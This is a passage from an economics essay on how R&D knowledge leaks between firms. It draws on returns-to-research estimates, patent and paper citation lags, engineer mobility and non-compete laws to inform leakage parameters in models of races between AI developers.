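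The median firm had $2.345 of yearly output for each dollar of accumulated research. Its output rose by 0.015 percent when its own accumulated research grew by 1 percent, and by 0.231 percent when that of technologically close firms did. Its market value fell by 0.086 percent when its product rivals' accumulated research grew by 1 percent. Lucking and colleagues assumed that half of this fall reflected lost output and half reflected lower prices.

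An extra dollar of research therefore added 3.5 cents a year to the firm's output through its own productivity and 54.2 cents to the output of others. The firm also took 10.1 cents of business from its rivals, which made up most of its private return but added nothing for society. The 44.1-point gap between the social and private returns is the 54.2 that others gained minus the 10.1 that rivals lost, so it understates the knowledge spillover.

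The ratio of roughly 4 to 1 depends heavily on the assumption about prices. If none of the fall in market value came from lost output, the private return would be 3.5 percent and the ratio about 16 to 1. If all of it did, the private return would be 23.7 percent and the ratio 2.4 to 1. The calculation also assumes that all firms have the same sales, research and connections to others. The social return does not depend on the assumption about prices, and the estimate behind it held up when Lucking and colleagues used the tax incentives. It was also about the same in 2015 as in 1985.

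The main weakness of this method for a race between AI developers is that it relies on firms unlike the leading developers. Bloom and colleagues could separate the effects of shared knowledge from those of rivalry because many firms share a technology but not customers, or the reverse, whereas the leading AI developers share both. The 0.231 figure is an average over all the firms that could learn from a given piece of research, most of which probably did not compete with the firm that did it.

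Lucking and colleagues also found that firms did more research when their product rivals did. They report that a 10 percent rise in rivals' research is associated with a 5.4 percent rise in a firm's research relative to its sales, but their coefficient of 0.054 implies a rise of about 0.5 percent. This gives some support to race models in which the follower responds to the leader by investing more, but not to models that assume a large response.

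### Estimates for the whole economy

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, William Nordhaus (2005) studied how much of the value of innovation goes to the innovating firms across the American economy outside farming. He concluded that Schumpeterian profits, which firms make by capturing the returns from their innovations, were a minuscule fraction of the social returns. His 2004 version of the paper put the share at about 2.2 percent for 1948 to 2001, with most of the benefits going to consumers.

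The 2 percent that innovators keep is far below the 45 or 80 percent in the example above. Much of the difference probably arises because Mansfield's group mostly stopped counting benefits in 1973, while an economy goes on benefiting from an invention long after competition has eliminated the inventor's profit. Economy-wide productivity also includes advances that no firm paid for. A modeller who sets leakage at 98 percent because innovators keep 2 percent would be counting customers' gains as leakage to rivals.

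Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the average social return without tracing any individual spillover. They imagined that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but from then on it reaches every level of income a year late. The ratio of benefits to costs is

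(g/r) / (x/y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate (the rate at which future benefits lose value compared with present ones), and x/y is the share of national income that goes to research. For the United States, g is about 1.8 percent and x/y about 2.7 percent. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar of research yields about $13. The discount rate at which benefits and costs would be equal is 67 percent, which is comparable to the other social returns.

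This assumes that formal research causes all growth in productivity, so Jones and Summers also calculated versions with broader costs. Counting investment in the equipment that puts new ideas to use raises the cost from 2.7 to 6.7 percent of national income. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that this still leaves benefits of $5.30 for every dollar spent and a yearly return of 27 percent. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, gave the range of Jones and Summers's estimates as $4 to $20 per dollar.

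The method cannot be used to measure leakage because national income nets out whatever one firm takes from another, which is an advantage for economic policy. If Birch copies Alder's system and wins $10 million of Alder's sales, the loss cancels the gain and the social return stays the same, even though the copying could decide who wins in a race model.

Newer work does not measure what rivals gain any more directly. For example, *Internal Rates of Return for Public R&D from VECM Estimates for 17 OECD Countries* (Ziesemer, 2024) estimates the returns to government-funded research. Governments often fund research so that others can use it, so its returns are a poor guide to how much knowledge leaks from a firm that is trying to keep secrets.

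### The same gap with high and low leakage

In most of these studies, customers probably received a large part of the gap between social and private returns. Mansfield, in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, cites Manuel Trajtenberg's estimate that research on CT scanners had a social return of about 270 percent. Trajtenberg inferred the benefits from hospitals' choices of scanner, so the estimate reflects buyers' gains rather than how much rival manufacturers learned.

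Other benefits go to distant industries. In a study of 33 industries between 1948 and 1966, Nestor Terleckyj found that manufacturing research returned about 30 percent through the industry's own productivity and also had a very substantial effect on productivity elsewhere. None of Mansfield's 17 innovations led to innovations in other industries, so his estimates leave out this kind of spillover. Jones and Summers include it, along with benefits that take decades to appear.

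An example with two invented firms, Alder and Birch, shows how little the gap between private and social returns reveals about leakage. Suppose Alder invests $100 million and gets back $125 million a year later, while the benefits to everyone, including Alder, total $156 million. These figures match the private return of 25 percent and the social return of 56 percent that Mansfield's group found. The remaining $31 million goes to others, and the table shows three ways of dividing it, in millions of dollars.

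| | Little leakage | High leakage, weak price competition | High leakage, strong price competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 26 | 2 | 27 |
| Other industries | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Birch | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Total to others | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Share of Alder's advance that Birch can reproduce | 5% | 90% | 90% |

The private and social returns are the same in all three cases. In the first, Alder's customers get a better product and Birch learns almost nothing. In the second, Birch learns nearly everything and earns $25 million from it.

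In the last column, even an exact record of who received the money would not show how much Birch learned from Alder. Birch has copied nearly all of Alder's advance, but the two firms then compete on price until Birch makes no profit and the gains pass to customers. Imitators' profits, which Mansfield's group did measure, can therefore be tiny when leakage is high. AI developers that sell similar models at falling prices may be in this position, so even a detailed breakdown of who profits from AI would not show how much they learn from one another.

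### A ceiling, and some evidence on who can learn

The estimates can still be used to put an upper bound on rivals' monetary gains, if the modeller adds back any losses that were subtracted. Lucking and colleagues calculate that 54.2 of the 57.7 points of social return, or 94 percent, arose at other firms. Rivals as a group cannot have gained more than this from the knowledge the research produced. Birch's diffusion share in the earlier example is also 94 percent, but this is a coincidence.

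A ceiling of 94 percent doesn't rule out much. If the 54.2 cents had been spread evenly over the other 1,984 firms in the sample, each would have gained less than 0.03 cents a year from an extra dollar of research. The benefits are concentrated among firms with similar technology, but these estimates don't show how much any one of them received. The estimates also don't put a ceiling on Birch's capability, since Birch could match Alder without earning anything.

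Firm-level data are more informative about which followers can learn. Lucking and colleagues found that research by firms with similar technology raised a firm's productivity. Research by firms that sold in the same markets had no significant effect once they controlled for technological closeness. Competitors apparently learned little from a rival unless they worked in the same technical fields, which is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity. Bloom and colleagues likewise found that smaller firms' research produced lower social returns because these firms worked more in technological niches, where presumably fewer others could use the results.

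This support is indirect, because firms with similar patents may also get more out of one another's work because it is more relevant to them. A stronger test would be whether a firm that cut its own research then learned less from the same neighbours. Lucking and colleagues' measure of closeness can't show this, because they calculated it from all of a firm's patents between 1970 and 2006. A firm that closed its laboratories in 1990 still counts as equally close to its old neighbours in 2000. On this measure, an AI developer that lost its chips or its best researchers would look just as able to learn from others as before.

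## Patent citations and the speed at which knowledge travels

Patents provide more direct evidence of who learned from an innovation than profits and prices, which mainly show who gained from it. A US patent lists earlier patents on which the new invention builds. The legal purpose of these citations is to mark off what the earlier patents already cover. But each citation also connects two inventions with known dates, owners and inventors' addresses, so economists can use citations to estimate where knowledge goes and how long it takes to get there.

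A single patent citation is weak evidence that knowledge flowed between firms, so researchers need thousands of citations to draw any conclusions about those flows. Suppose Birch receives a patent on a data-centre cooling system in 2030, and the patent cites one that Alder received in 2026. Birch's engineers may have learned something from Alder's invention and used it four years later, or they may have heard of Alder's patent only from a lawyer, after finishing their own design. They may also have learned a great deal from Alder that neither firm patented.

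### When citations peak

Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High are the Giants' Shoulders*, took a random 1 percent of US patents granted between 1975 and 1992. These 12,592 patents contained 81,777 citations. The most common lag between a citing patent and the patent it cited was about three years, but the median was about ten and the mean about sixteen, because inventors keep citing some patents for many decades.

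Two processes produce this pattern. A new idea takes time to reach other inventors, so they rarely cite it at first. Later, newer ideas make it obsolete, and the citations tail off. Caballero and Jaffe combined the two in a citation function:

a = p × e^(−β(N_t − N_v)) × (1 − e^(−γ(t − v)))

- a is the rate at which inventions from year t use ideas from an earlier year v.
- N_t and N_v are the total numbers of ideas that inventors had produced by each of those years, so the difference is everything added in between.
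- β is the rate of obsolescence, or how quickly new ideas reduce the usefulness of old ones.
- γ is the rate of diffusion. The last bracket is the probability that an inventor has seen an idea that is t − v years old.
- p is the potency of the older ideas, meaning how useful they were before any of them went out of date. (Caballero and Jaffe write it as δ, but it has nothing to do with the diffusion rate δ in race models.)

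In the simplest version of the model, ideas become obsolete with time rather than with the number of new ideas. The estimated rate of obsolescence is 0.074 a year, and the estimated rate of diffusion is 0.816. The table applies these rates to an idea with a potency of 100 percent.

| Years since the idea | Chance that an inventor has seen it | Usefulness remaining | Rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|
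| 1 | 56% | 93% | 52% |
| 2 | 80% | 86% | 69% |
| 3 | 91% | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 98% | 69% | 68% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 23% | 23% |

The exact peak comes at ln(1 + γ/β)/γ years, which is 3.0 years here and matches the most common lag in the data. Inventors see an idea sooner, after an average of 1/γ, or 1.2 years, and the other versions of the estimate give about 1.4. Caballero and Jaffe noted that this agrees with Mansfield's survey, in which rivals generally knew of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months.

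A shorter citation lag can also come from faster obsolescence, with no change in how fast knowledge travels. Caballero and Jaffe estimated that obsolescence rose from about 3 percent a year at the start of the twentieth century to 10 to 12 percent in 1990. If the diffusion rate γ stays at 0.816, raising the obsolescence rate β from 0.03 to 0.12 moves the peak in citations from 4.1 years to 2.5. Inferring the speed of leakage from citation lags therefore requires separating the two rates.

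The distinction also affects the choice of a leakage parameter. Sytsma's 15 percent a year is a rate of obsolescence, and Caballero and Jaffe estimate that diffusion is about ten times as fast as obsolescence. But γ can't simply replace Sytsma's figure, because it measures how quickly inventors see an idea, and seeing an idea is far from being able to match the firm that had it. γ implies that about 6 percent of the inventors who have not yet seen an idea see it each month, which happens to be fairly close to the 10.6 percent of the capability gap that leakage closes each month in Gan's model.

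Caballero and Jaffe's model fitted the data much better, with squared errors about 30 percent lower, when old ideas lost their usefulness according to the number of new patents instead of the number of years. Diffusion in their model depends on calendar time, so when invention speeds up, a larger share of the useful ideas is too recent for most inventors to have seen. If this holds for AI, a follower that needs a year to hear about the leader's methods falls further behind when the leader discovers more in that year. However, Caballero and Jaffe assumed without testing that the speed of diffusion had stayed constant over time, and email and online preprints have surely increased it since.

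Caballero and Jaffe also estimated that an average idea from the start of the twentieth century had generated about five times as much spillover as a recent one. This result is less certain because it depends on how they interpreted a rise in citations per patent, from 5.0 in 1975 to 7.6 in 1992. They attributed the rise to changes in citation practices, such as computer searches. If inventors were instead making more use of older work, the decline in spillovers would be smaller or might disappear.

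### Neighbours, countries and firms

Knowledge may reach some rivals long before others. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) tests whether inventors learn more from people nearby. Simply counting local citations would not settle this, since Silicon Valley chip patents receive many local citations partly because so many chip designers work there.

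To allow for this, they matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same technical class and about the same date that did not cite the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of every 100 citing patents come from the same metropolitan area as the original, while 5 of every 100 controls do. The 5 reflect the industry's geographic concentration, and local knowledge flows might explain the other 7.

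Jaffe and colleagues found an excess of local citations within countries, states and metropolitan areas, and it was particularly significant within metropolitan areas. The excess faded slowly as the cited patents aged. It may arise partly because inventors who change employers often stay in the same area and take their knowledge with them. On this evidence, an AI developer in San Francisco would probably learn of a neighbour's new method sooner than a developer in Beijing would, even if both could eventually read the same paper.

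Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1999), in *International Knowledge Flows*, compared citations among patents by inventors in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. National borders reduced the flow of knowledge considerably but did not come close to stopping it. Patents whose inventors lived in the same country were typically 30 to 80 percent more likely to cite each other than patents from different countries, and domestic citations came sooner.

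Technical closeness mattered far more than nationality. Patents in the same class were about 100 times as likely to cite each other as patents in different classes. Lucking and colleagues similarly found that firms benefit from research in similar technologies. The citation result also suggests that a foreign follower working on the same problems as the leader can learn more easily from it than a domestic firm in another field can.

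Firms were also more likely to cite their own patents than other firms' patents, and they did so sooner. These citations are not spillovers, because the firm paid for the original research. But they show that the leader tends to build on its own results before its rivals can, which renews part of its head start.

Japanese citations typically came sooner than those from other countries, as Jaffe and Trajtenberg also found. Mansfield's comparison of Japanese and American firms had suggested a similar pattern. Because the two kinds of data are quite different, their agreement makes it more plausible that firms in some countries learn faster. But Japanese inventors may have worked on technologies in which everyone cites recent patents, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

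### The dispute over controls and examiners

The excess of local citations depends on how well the controls match. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean argued in 2005 that the technical classes Jaffe's team had used were too broad, because one class can contain quite different technologies, each with its own geographical centre. If one city specialises in a narrow kind of optical sensor, for example, its inventors will cite one another often, while controls from the wider class of optical devices will come from all over the country. The difference would look like a local spillover even if nobody in the city had learned anything from a neighbour. When Thompson and Fox-Kean chose controls from much narrower categories, the excess within states and metropolitan areas largely disappeared, but the excess within countries remained.

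Jaffe and colleagues responded with a published comment in the same year. There is a reasonable case for broader controls. In a very narrow category, many citing patents have no suitable match, and those that have one may be unusual. Narrow controls can also remove part of what the researcher is trying to measure. Inventors in one city may all work on the same kind of sensor because they learned about it from one another, and a control from that group would hide the effect. Narrow controls may therefore understate local spillovers, though broad ones probably overstate them.

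Later researchers varied the controls to see how much the results depend on them. For instance, *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* repeats the test with American patents from 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, follows each group for ten years, and uses several measures of technical closeness. The dispute matters less for AI races between countries than it might seem, because the national effect still appeared with the narrower match.

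The other main criticism is that inventors do not choose all the citations. According to Caballero and Jaffe, the patent examiner makes the final decision after an exchange with the inventor and their attorneys. Applicants have a legal duty to disclose earlier patents they know about. They have some reason to keep the list short, because each citation may narrow what they can claim, but leaving out an important one can invalidate the patent. Examiners may also add citations to patents that the inventor has never seen.

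Citations added by examiners do not necessarily undermine the geographical results. If examiners ignore where inventors live, their citations will dilute an excess of local citations rather than create one. Examiners' citations can also serve as a control, since they concern the same technology as the inventors' citations on the same patent. Comparing the two has produced further evidence of local spillovers without the need to find a matching patent.

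Citations added by examiners are a bigger problem for estimates of speed. An examiner with a searchable database can find a patent soon after it appears, long before most engineers in the field have heard of it. These citations shorten the measured lag and may make diffusion look faster than it was. The estimate of one to two years is still credible because the managers Mansfield surveyed gave a similar figure, independently of patent examiners.

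### Scientific papers and AI research

Scientists choose their own citations and usually have reasons to publish quickly, so papers may give a cleaner measure than patents. James Adams, Roger Clemmons and Paula Stephan estimated the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Publication may spread knowledge faster than patents do. But scientific results may also go out of date faster, which would make citations peak earlier even if knowledge spread at the same speed.

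*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams and Clemmons, 2013) reported that the lag between citing and cited papers averaged six years in data from 1981 to 1999. The average is longer than the most common lag because scientists continue to cite old papers. Complex papers took longer to spread. Lags were shorter for larger teams and, as the idea of absorptive capacity would predict, where firms did more research. The paper found no evidence that scientists strategically delayed the spread of their work, but its data end before AI companies had much reason to hold back papers about their best models.

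*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measures how far Chinese research topics lagged behind American ones, using a database of 712,878 AI publications from 2000 to 2019. It lists the keywords in each year's papers by purely American teams and by purely Chinese teams. It then matches each American year to the Chinese year with the most similar keywords, measured by the share of all keywords in the two lists that appear in both. If the American keywords of 2007 most resemble the Chinese keywords of 2016, the lag for 2007 is nine years.

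That was the longest lag Min and colleagues found. The average for 2000 to 2009 was 5.6 years. The lag then fell from five years in 2010 to one year in 2015, and they reported that it had disappeared by 2018.

The data exaggerate this convergence because the last Chinese papers are from 2019. For American research from 2018, the method could not have found a lag of more than one year, even if the real lag had been five. For research from 2015, the longest lag it could have found was four years. The measured lag of one year is well below that, so the narrowing up to 2015 probably reflects a real change, but there is very little evidence that the lag had vanished by 2018.

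Countries can work on the same topics but differ in the quality of their work. China still had a much smaller share of the papers at leading AI conferences than the United States. The number of purely Chinese papers among the most cited fifth had risen from about half the expected number to nearly the expected number, while American papers almost always exceeded the expected number by at least half. A Chinese laboratory could start on a topic in the same year as an American one and still need years to match its results. Topics can also converge because researchers in both countries read the same public papers, wherever those come from. Min and colleagues pointed to open sharing of algorithms and papers as one reason for China's rapid progress. More than 70 percent of the AI papers with a Chinese author came from teams entirely in China.

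More recently, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and concluded that knowledge had begun to spread significantly faster in all five AI subfields they compared. Citation counts can exaggerate such a change, because the number of AI papers has also grown enormously. If twice as many researchers are writing papers, a good paper will collect its first citations sooner even if each researcher takes as long as before to hear of it. Quick citation also doesn't show that a rival developer has used the method.

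Much of the other work on the spread of AI is about its users. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) points out that there are few quantitative models of AI diffusion, and its examples include a survey at an American university and data on more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A bank's adoption of a chatbot counts as diffusion in this sense, even though the bank has not learned how to build one.

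Papers and patents also omit what AI developers keep secret. An engineer may hear about an unpublished training method from a friend at another company, or a follower may train its model on a leader's outputs, and neither transfer may produce a citation. Citation data will therefore tend to miss more of the leakage that leaders try to prevent than of the leakage they permit.

### Why a citation takes longer than a copy

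A citation lag measures how long an invention takes to contribute to another. Someone has to hear of the original, think of something further, make it work and patent the result. A firm that only wants to copy a product can skip the search for something new. In Caballero and Jaffe's estimates, hearing of an invention takes a little over a year on average, while citations peak after about three years.

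A faithful copy may even leave no citation. In the earlier example, Birch took eight months to develop a system as good as Alder's. If the system contained nothing new, Birch could not patent it, and a researcher using patent data would see no sign that Birch had learned anything. If a third firm patented an improvement four years after Alder's patent and cited it, the data would show a lag of four years, although Birch had been selling its version for most of that time. A modeller who used the three-year peak as the follower's lag would be counting the time that rivals spent inventing something else. The mean lag of sixteen years is even less suitable, because it mostly reflects how long old inventions remain useful.

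## Knowledge carried by engineers and inventors who change employers

An engineer who leaves Alder for Birch can take knowledge that neither firm has patented or published, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. Managers in the Yale survey rated hiring a rival's researchers as a moderately effective way to learn what the rival had done. Arrow had pointed out in 1962 that workers spread information when they change firms, and that the law can stop only some of it.

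Job changes are easier to observe than the knowledge that people take with them. A patent names its inventors and its owner, so an inventor whose successive patents belong to different firms has probably changed jobs. Most research on mobility identifies job changes this way, then uses citations to check whether the new employer builds on the recruit's earlier work.

### What recruits bring with them

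Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut published one of the first of these studies in 1999. They followed semiconductor patent holders and found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, where engineers often changed firms but rarely moved away. In Silicon Valley in the 1970s, more than 35 percent of employees at local electronics firms left in an average year. The regional pattern supports the idea that job moves explain part of the excess of local citations. But engineers in such regions may also meet more often outside work, so comparing regions can't show that the moves themselves carried the knowledge.

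In *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) followed 28 semiconductor engineers who had patented first for an American firm and later for a Korean or Taiwanese one, after discarding doubtful matches. The engineers received 82 patents after moving, and these made 572 citations to earlier patents. Of those citations, 8.4 percent went to the engineer's former firm, compared with 3.5 percent in a control group of patents from the same technical classes and dates. The difference is about 28 citations, or one per engineer. The engineers' patents did not cite their old region significantly more than the controls did, so the engineers seem to have carried their firm's knowledge rather than the region's.

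*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examines when hiring brings the most learning. An engineer's move from an American firm to a foreign one was more likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring firm depended less on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from the hiring firm's own, and when the engineer worked outside the hiring firm's core technologies. Moves within a country and between countries were about equally effective at transferring knowledge. If this carries over to AI, a newcomer would learn more from hiring a frontier researcher than another frontier developer would, since the leading developers already work on much the same things. But a small hint may be worth a lot to a developer close to the frontier, and patent citations would not show it.

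Studies of this kind tend to overstate what a move contributes, because a firm tries to hire people whose ideas it already finds useful, and often does so when it is entering their field anyway. *Markets for Inventors* provides evidence of the first problem. It found that the quality of IBM inventors' work affected how likely they were to move to another firm.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, reduced this bias by comparing citations before and after each move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Birch cites an Alder engineer's patents twice a year before hiring her and six times a year afterwards, while its citations to similar patents by other people rise from two a year to three. After the move, Birch cites her patents twice as often as the others. Citations to her patents also tripled while citations to the others grew by half, which is again a factor of two. If Birch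 had already been citing her patents four times a year, it would still cite them twice as often as the others after the move, but both sets of citations would have grown by half, so the move would have added nothing.

Singh and Agrawal found that firms had cited their future recruits' patents unusually often before hiring them. A firm's use of a recruit's earlier ideas still rose by about 202 percent after the move. The absolute numbers are small, from 0.0140 to 0.0396 citations per patent per year, so a recruit with ten earlier patents would bring the firm one additional citation roughly every four years.

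Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work. Inventors who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only a third of it. The recruit's share remained high over time, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as colleagues picked up the knowledge. A hire therefore differs from a leaked document, which everyone at Birch could read in a week, and Birch may lose much of the benefit if the recruit leaves.

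Samsung's entry into memory chips in 1983 shows how much recruited engineers might achieve, and how hard it is to isolate their contribution. According to Song and colleagues, Samsung opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley that employed up to 260 local engineers, some of them from IBM and Intel. Within six months the laboratory had mastered the design and production of 64K memory chips, although competitors had predicted that Samsung could not make them within three years. But Samsung had also licensed the chip's design from Micron, an American firm, and was investing heavily in its own research. The competitors' prediction is a poor estimate of how long Samsung would have taken without the recruits, especially since competitors may also have misjudged other factors.

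### Productivity and pay

Patents show that recruits use what they know, but not whether this helps their employers. Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, linked records of Danish manufacturers and their workers to identify firms that had hired from more productive ones. Those firms were more productive a year later. The average firm's gain was equivalent to 0.35 percent a year and lasted for several years. It was larger when the recruits had more education, skill or time at their old firm.

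The last of these results is consistent with recruits bringing knowledge from their former employer, because those who worked there longer had more time to learn. But a long tenure at a good firm may also indicate an able worker. The 0.35 percent gain is small, and it is an average across all kinds of manufacturing and recruits, so it is weak evidence of what an AI developer would gain from hiring someone who had run a competitor's largest training runs.

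*Productivity effects of knowledge transfers through inter-firm labour mobility*, a Swedish study, found that hiring from knowledge-intensive firms raised both productivity and employment, but that the productivity gain apparently required the hiring firm to have a certain level of knowledge already. This supports absorptive capacity more directly than the patent data did.

Engineers may pay for some of the knowledge they take to a new employer by accepting lower wages while they learn it. Suppose an engineer could earn $150,000 elsewhere but accepts $130,000 at Alder because of what she will learn there, and later moves to Birch for $190,000. By giving up $20,000, she has paid Alder in advance for some of that knowledge. In a 2005 study of Norwegian data, the economist Jarle Møen found that technical staff at research-intensive firms earned less early in their careers and more later. Møen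 concluded that the labour market compensates firms for at least some of the knowledge that leaves with their employees.

In Denmark, by contrast, Stoyanov and Zubanov estimated in *Money on the Table?* that hiring firms kept at least two-thirds of the gain in output from the knowledge new workers brought, while those workers received at most 6 percent of it as higher wages. Workers who expect so little extra pay later have little reason to accept lower pay at the start. Both results could still hold, since Møen studied technical staff over their careers and the Danish estimate covers everyone who moved from a more productive firm.

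The difference between these findings matters to an economist deciding whether to subsidise research, because knowledge that workers have paid for by accepting lower wages is not a true spillover. It matters much less in a race model, because Birch's capability rises by the same amount whether or not Alder paid its engineer less in earlier years. A modeller should include the transfer either way.

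### What happens when the law makes it harder to leave

A non-compete agreement bars employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Some American states enforce these agreements, others do not, and a few have changed their policy. These changes are useful to researchers because they affect how easily people can move between employers but have little to do with the quality of anyone's ideas.

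California has refused to enforce most non-competes since the nineteenth century. *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischmann and Rebitzer, 2005) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Other Californian computer clusters had similar rates, which suggests that the law played some part. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although the same law applied to them. The study could not rule out other causes, such as local culture.

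A change in Michigan law provided a better test. Non-competes had been void there under a 1905 law, which the legislature repealed in March 1985 as part of a general reform of competition law, apparently without noticing that this made non-competes enforceable. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had been active before the change in Michigan or in other states that did not enforce non-competes.

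After the repeal, inventors in Michigan became 19.8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states and excluding those at car firms. The number of moves in Michigan levelled off while it kept rising elsewhere. The 19.8 percent figure comes from a draft, but Marx and colleagues reported an effect in the same direction in the published 2009 study.

Non-competes reduced job moves more among inventors who mostly built on their own firm's patents or who specialised in a narrow technical field. A speech-recognition scientist, unlike a general programmer, has few potential employers that do not compete with the current one. These specialists also have the knowledge that rivals most want, so a non-compete could reduce knowledge leakage by more than it reduces the number of moves.

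The Michigan study measured moves but didn't measure the knowledge that moved, while later studies also looked at innovation. *Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024) examined 26 changes in how strictly states enforced non-competes between 1991 and 2016, most of which made enforcement stricter. For an average-sized increase in strictness, patenting in the state fell by 13 percent and inventors' moves by 22 percent. Reinmuth and Rockall found no significant effect on applications to start new businesses, and concluded that patenting probably fell in large part because inventors moved less.

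Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, also found that stricter enforcement reduced patenting and mobility. But it led firms to invest more in R&D, apparently because their staff could not easily take the research to a competitor. It is hard to explain why more R&D came with fewer patents unless something else, such as the exchange of knowledge between firms, had deteriorated. Contrary to Reinmuth and Rockall, Johnson and colleagues found that fewer new businesses started, which could account for some of the decline in patenting.

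If reduced mobility caused the whole 13 percent decline that Reinmuth and Rockall estimate, a 10 percent fall in moves would go with about a 6 percent fall in patents. This ratio can't serve as a leakage parameter because it covers all inventors in a state, including those whom leaders hire from followers, and a state total doesn't measure the gap between any two firms. If anything, these results suggest that free movement speeds up everyone. A race model in which leakage helps only the follower would miss this, because the leader also recruits.

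Changing the law to enforce non-competes might not slow a follower much, either. The University of Michigan's *Locked in* describes research estimating that if California enforced non-competes as strictly as Florida, the average stay in a technology job would lengthen by 7.5 percent compared with other jobs. For someone who would otherwise have left after two years, that is less than two months. But the delay could be longer for a few specialists whose employers would enforce a full year's ban.

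### Researchers who move between AI developers

Many of the leading American AI developers are based in California, where they cannot rely on non-competes. Counts of moves between them come mostly from online career profiles. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks such profiles, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The estimate gives some idea of which way experience was moving, but it counts someone who designed a training method the same as someone who built the billing system. It also partly reflects how fast each company was hiring.

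Moves between countries may matter less for AI than they did for memory chips. In 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked overseas, 12 of them for American companies. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied about 200 researchers behind the papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and found that more than half had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. DeepSeek could read a large published literature on AI, while Samsung needed manufacturing know-how that hardly anyone had written down. If American developers publish less, Chinese developers may depend more on recruits, as Samsung did.

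Some departing employees start a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. Earlier, in the semiconductor industry, engineers from Fairchild founded Intel.

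Cases where employees leave to found a new company don't fit easily into a leakage parameter, because the old employer loses their ability to do new research and the new company gains it. The new company can then overtake the old employer, which leakage alone would not allow. A modeller could represent the departure as a one-time transfer of research capacity and use the leakage parameter only for what the founders already knew.

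Trade-secret suits give a rare view of what companies believe their former employees took, but an accusation is not evidence that a rival benefited. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In September it also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to steal secrets or that the recruits had used them there. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint. The ruling addressed only xAI's allegations, so it does not settle whether OpenAI gained any knowledge from the recruits.

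In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly involved with technology companies in China. Prosecutors had to prove what Ding took and what he intended, but not that any company had built something with it. The verdict therefore confirms that employees steal trade secrets, but doesn't show how much this theft helped anyone.

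Court cases also over-represent copied files, which leave a trail on a company's computers, compared with knowledge an engineer remembers, such as that a certain approach failed. American law generally lets people use their general skill and experience in a new job, but even the people involved are often unsure what counts as general skill and what counts as a trade secret.

### How someone could measure the months saved per hire

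No one has published an estimate of how many months an AI developer gains by hiring a researcher from a rival. To produce one, an economist would need dated records of progress on particular technical problems, a list of who joined which team and what they had worked on before, and a way to estimate how the teams would have done without the new hires.

Researchers could use a visa lottery to estimate how much a hire speeds up a team's work. Suppose 40 teams at Birch are working on similar problems, and each offers a job to a different engineer at Alder who needs a visa that the government awards by lottery. Twenty engineers get the visa and join, and their teams finish in nine months on average. The other 20 teams take twelve. Since luck alone decided which teams got their recruit, the three-month difference is a fair estimate of how much time a hire saved.

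Those three months still combine Alder's secrets with the engineer's general ability. The other 20 teams could help separate the two. If they hired equally able engineers from outside the leading developers, also at random, and finished in ten months, then two of the three months came from having another good engineer and one from knowing Alder's secrets. A race model should count only that one month as leakage and include the other two in Birch's own research.

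Real data would be much messier because AI developers have fewer comparable teams, keep their progress secret, and would not assign recruits at random. However, visa lotteries provide random variation that does not depend on a firm's choices. Marx and colleagues mention another such approach, which is to measure spillovers from researchers who died unexpectedly.

Even a good estimate for teams could not simply be multiplied by the number of hires. A second engineer from the same Alder team would know many of the same things as the first. A model's release date also depends on the slowest part of the project, so saving a month on data preparation does not bring the release forward if the chips arrive late. If an engineer's departure also delays Alder by a month, the gap between the companies shrinks by that month as well as by the time Birch saved, though Birch learned nothing extra.

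## Drugs, semiconductors and Cold War espionage as comparison cases

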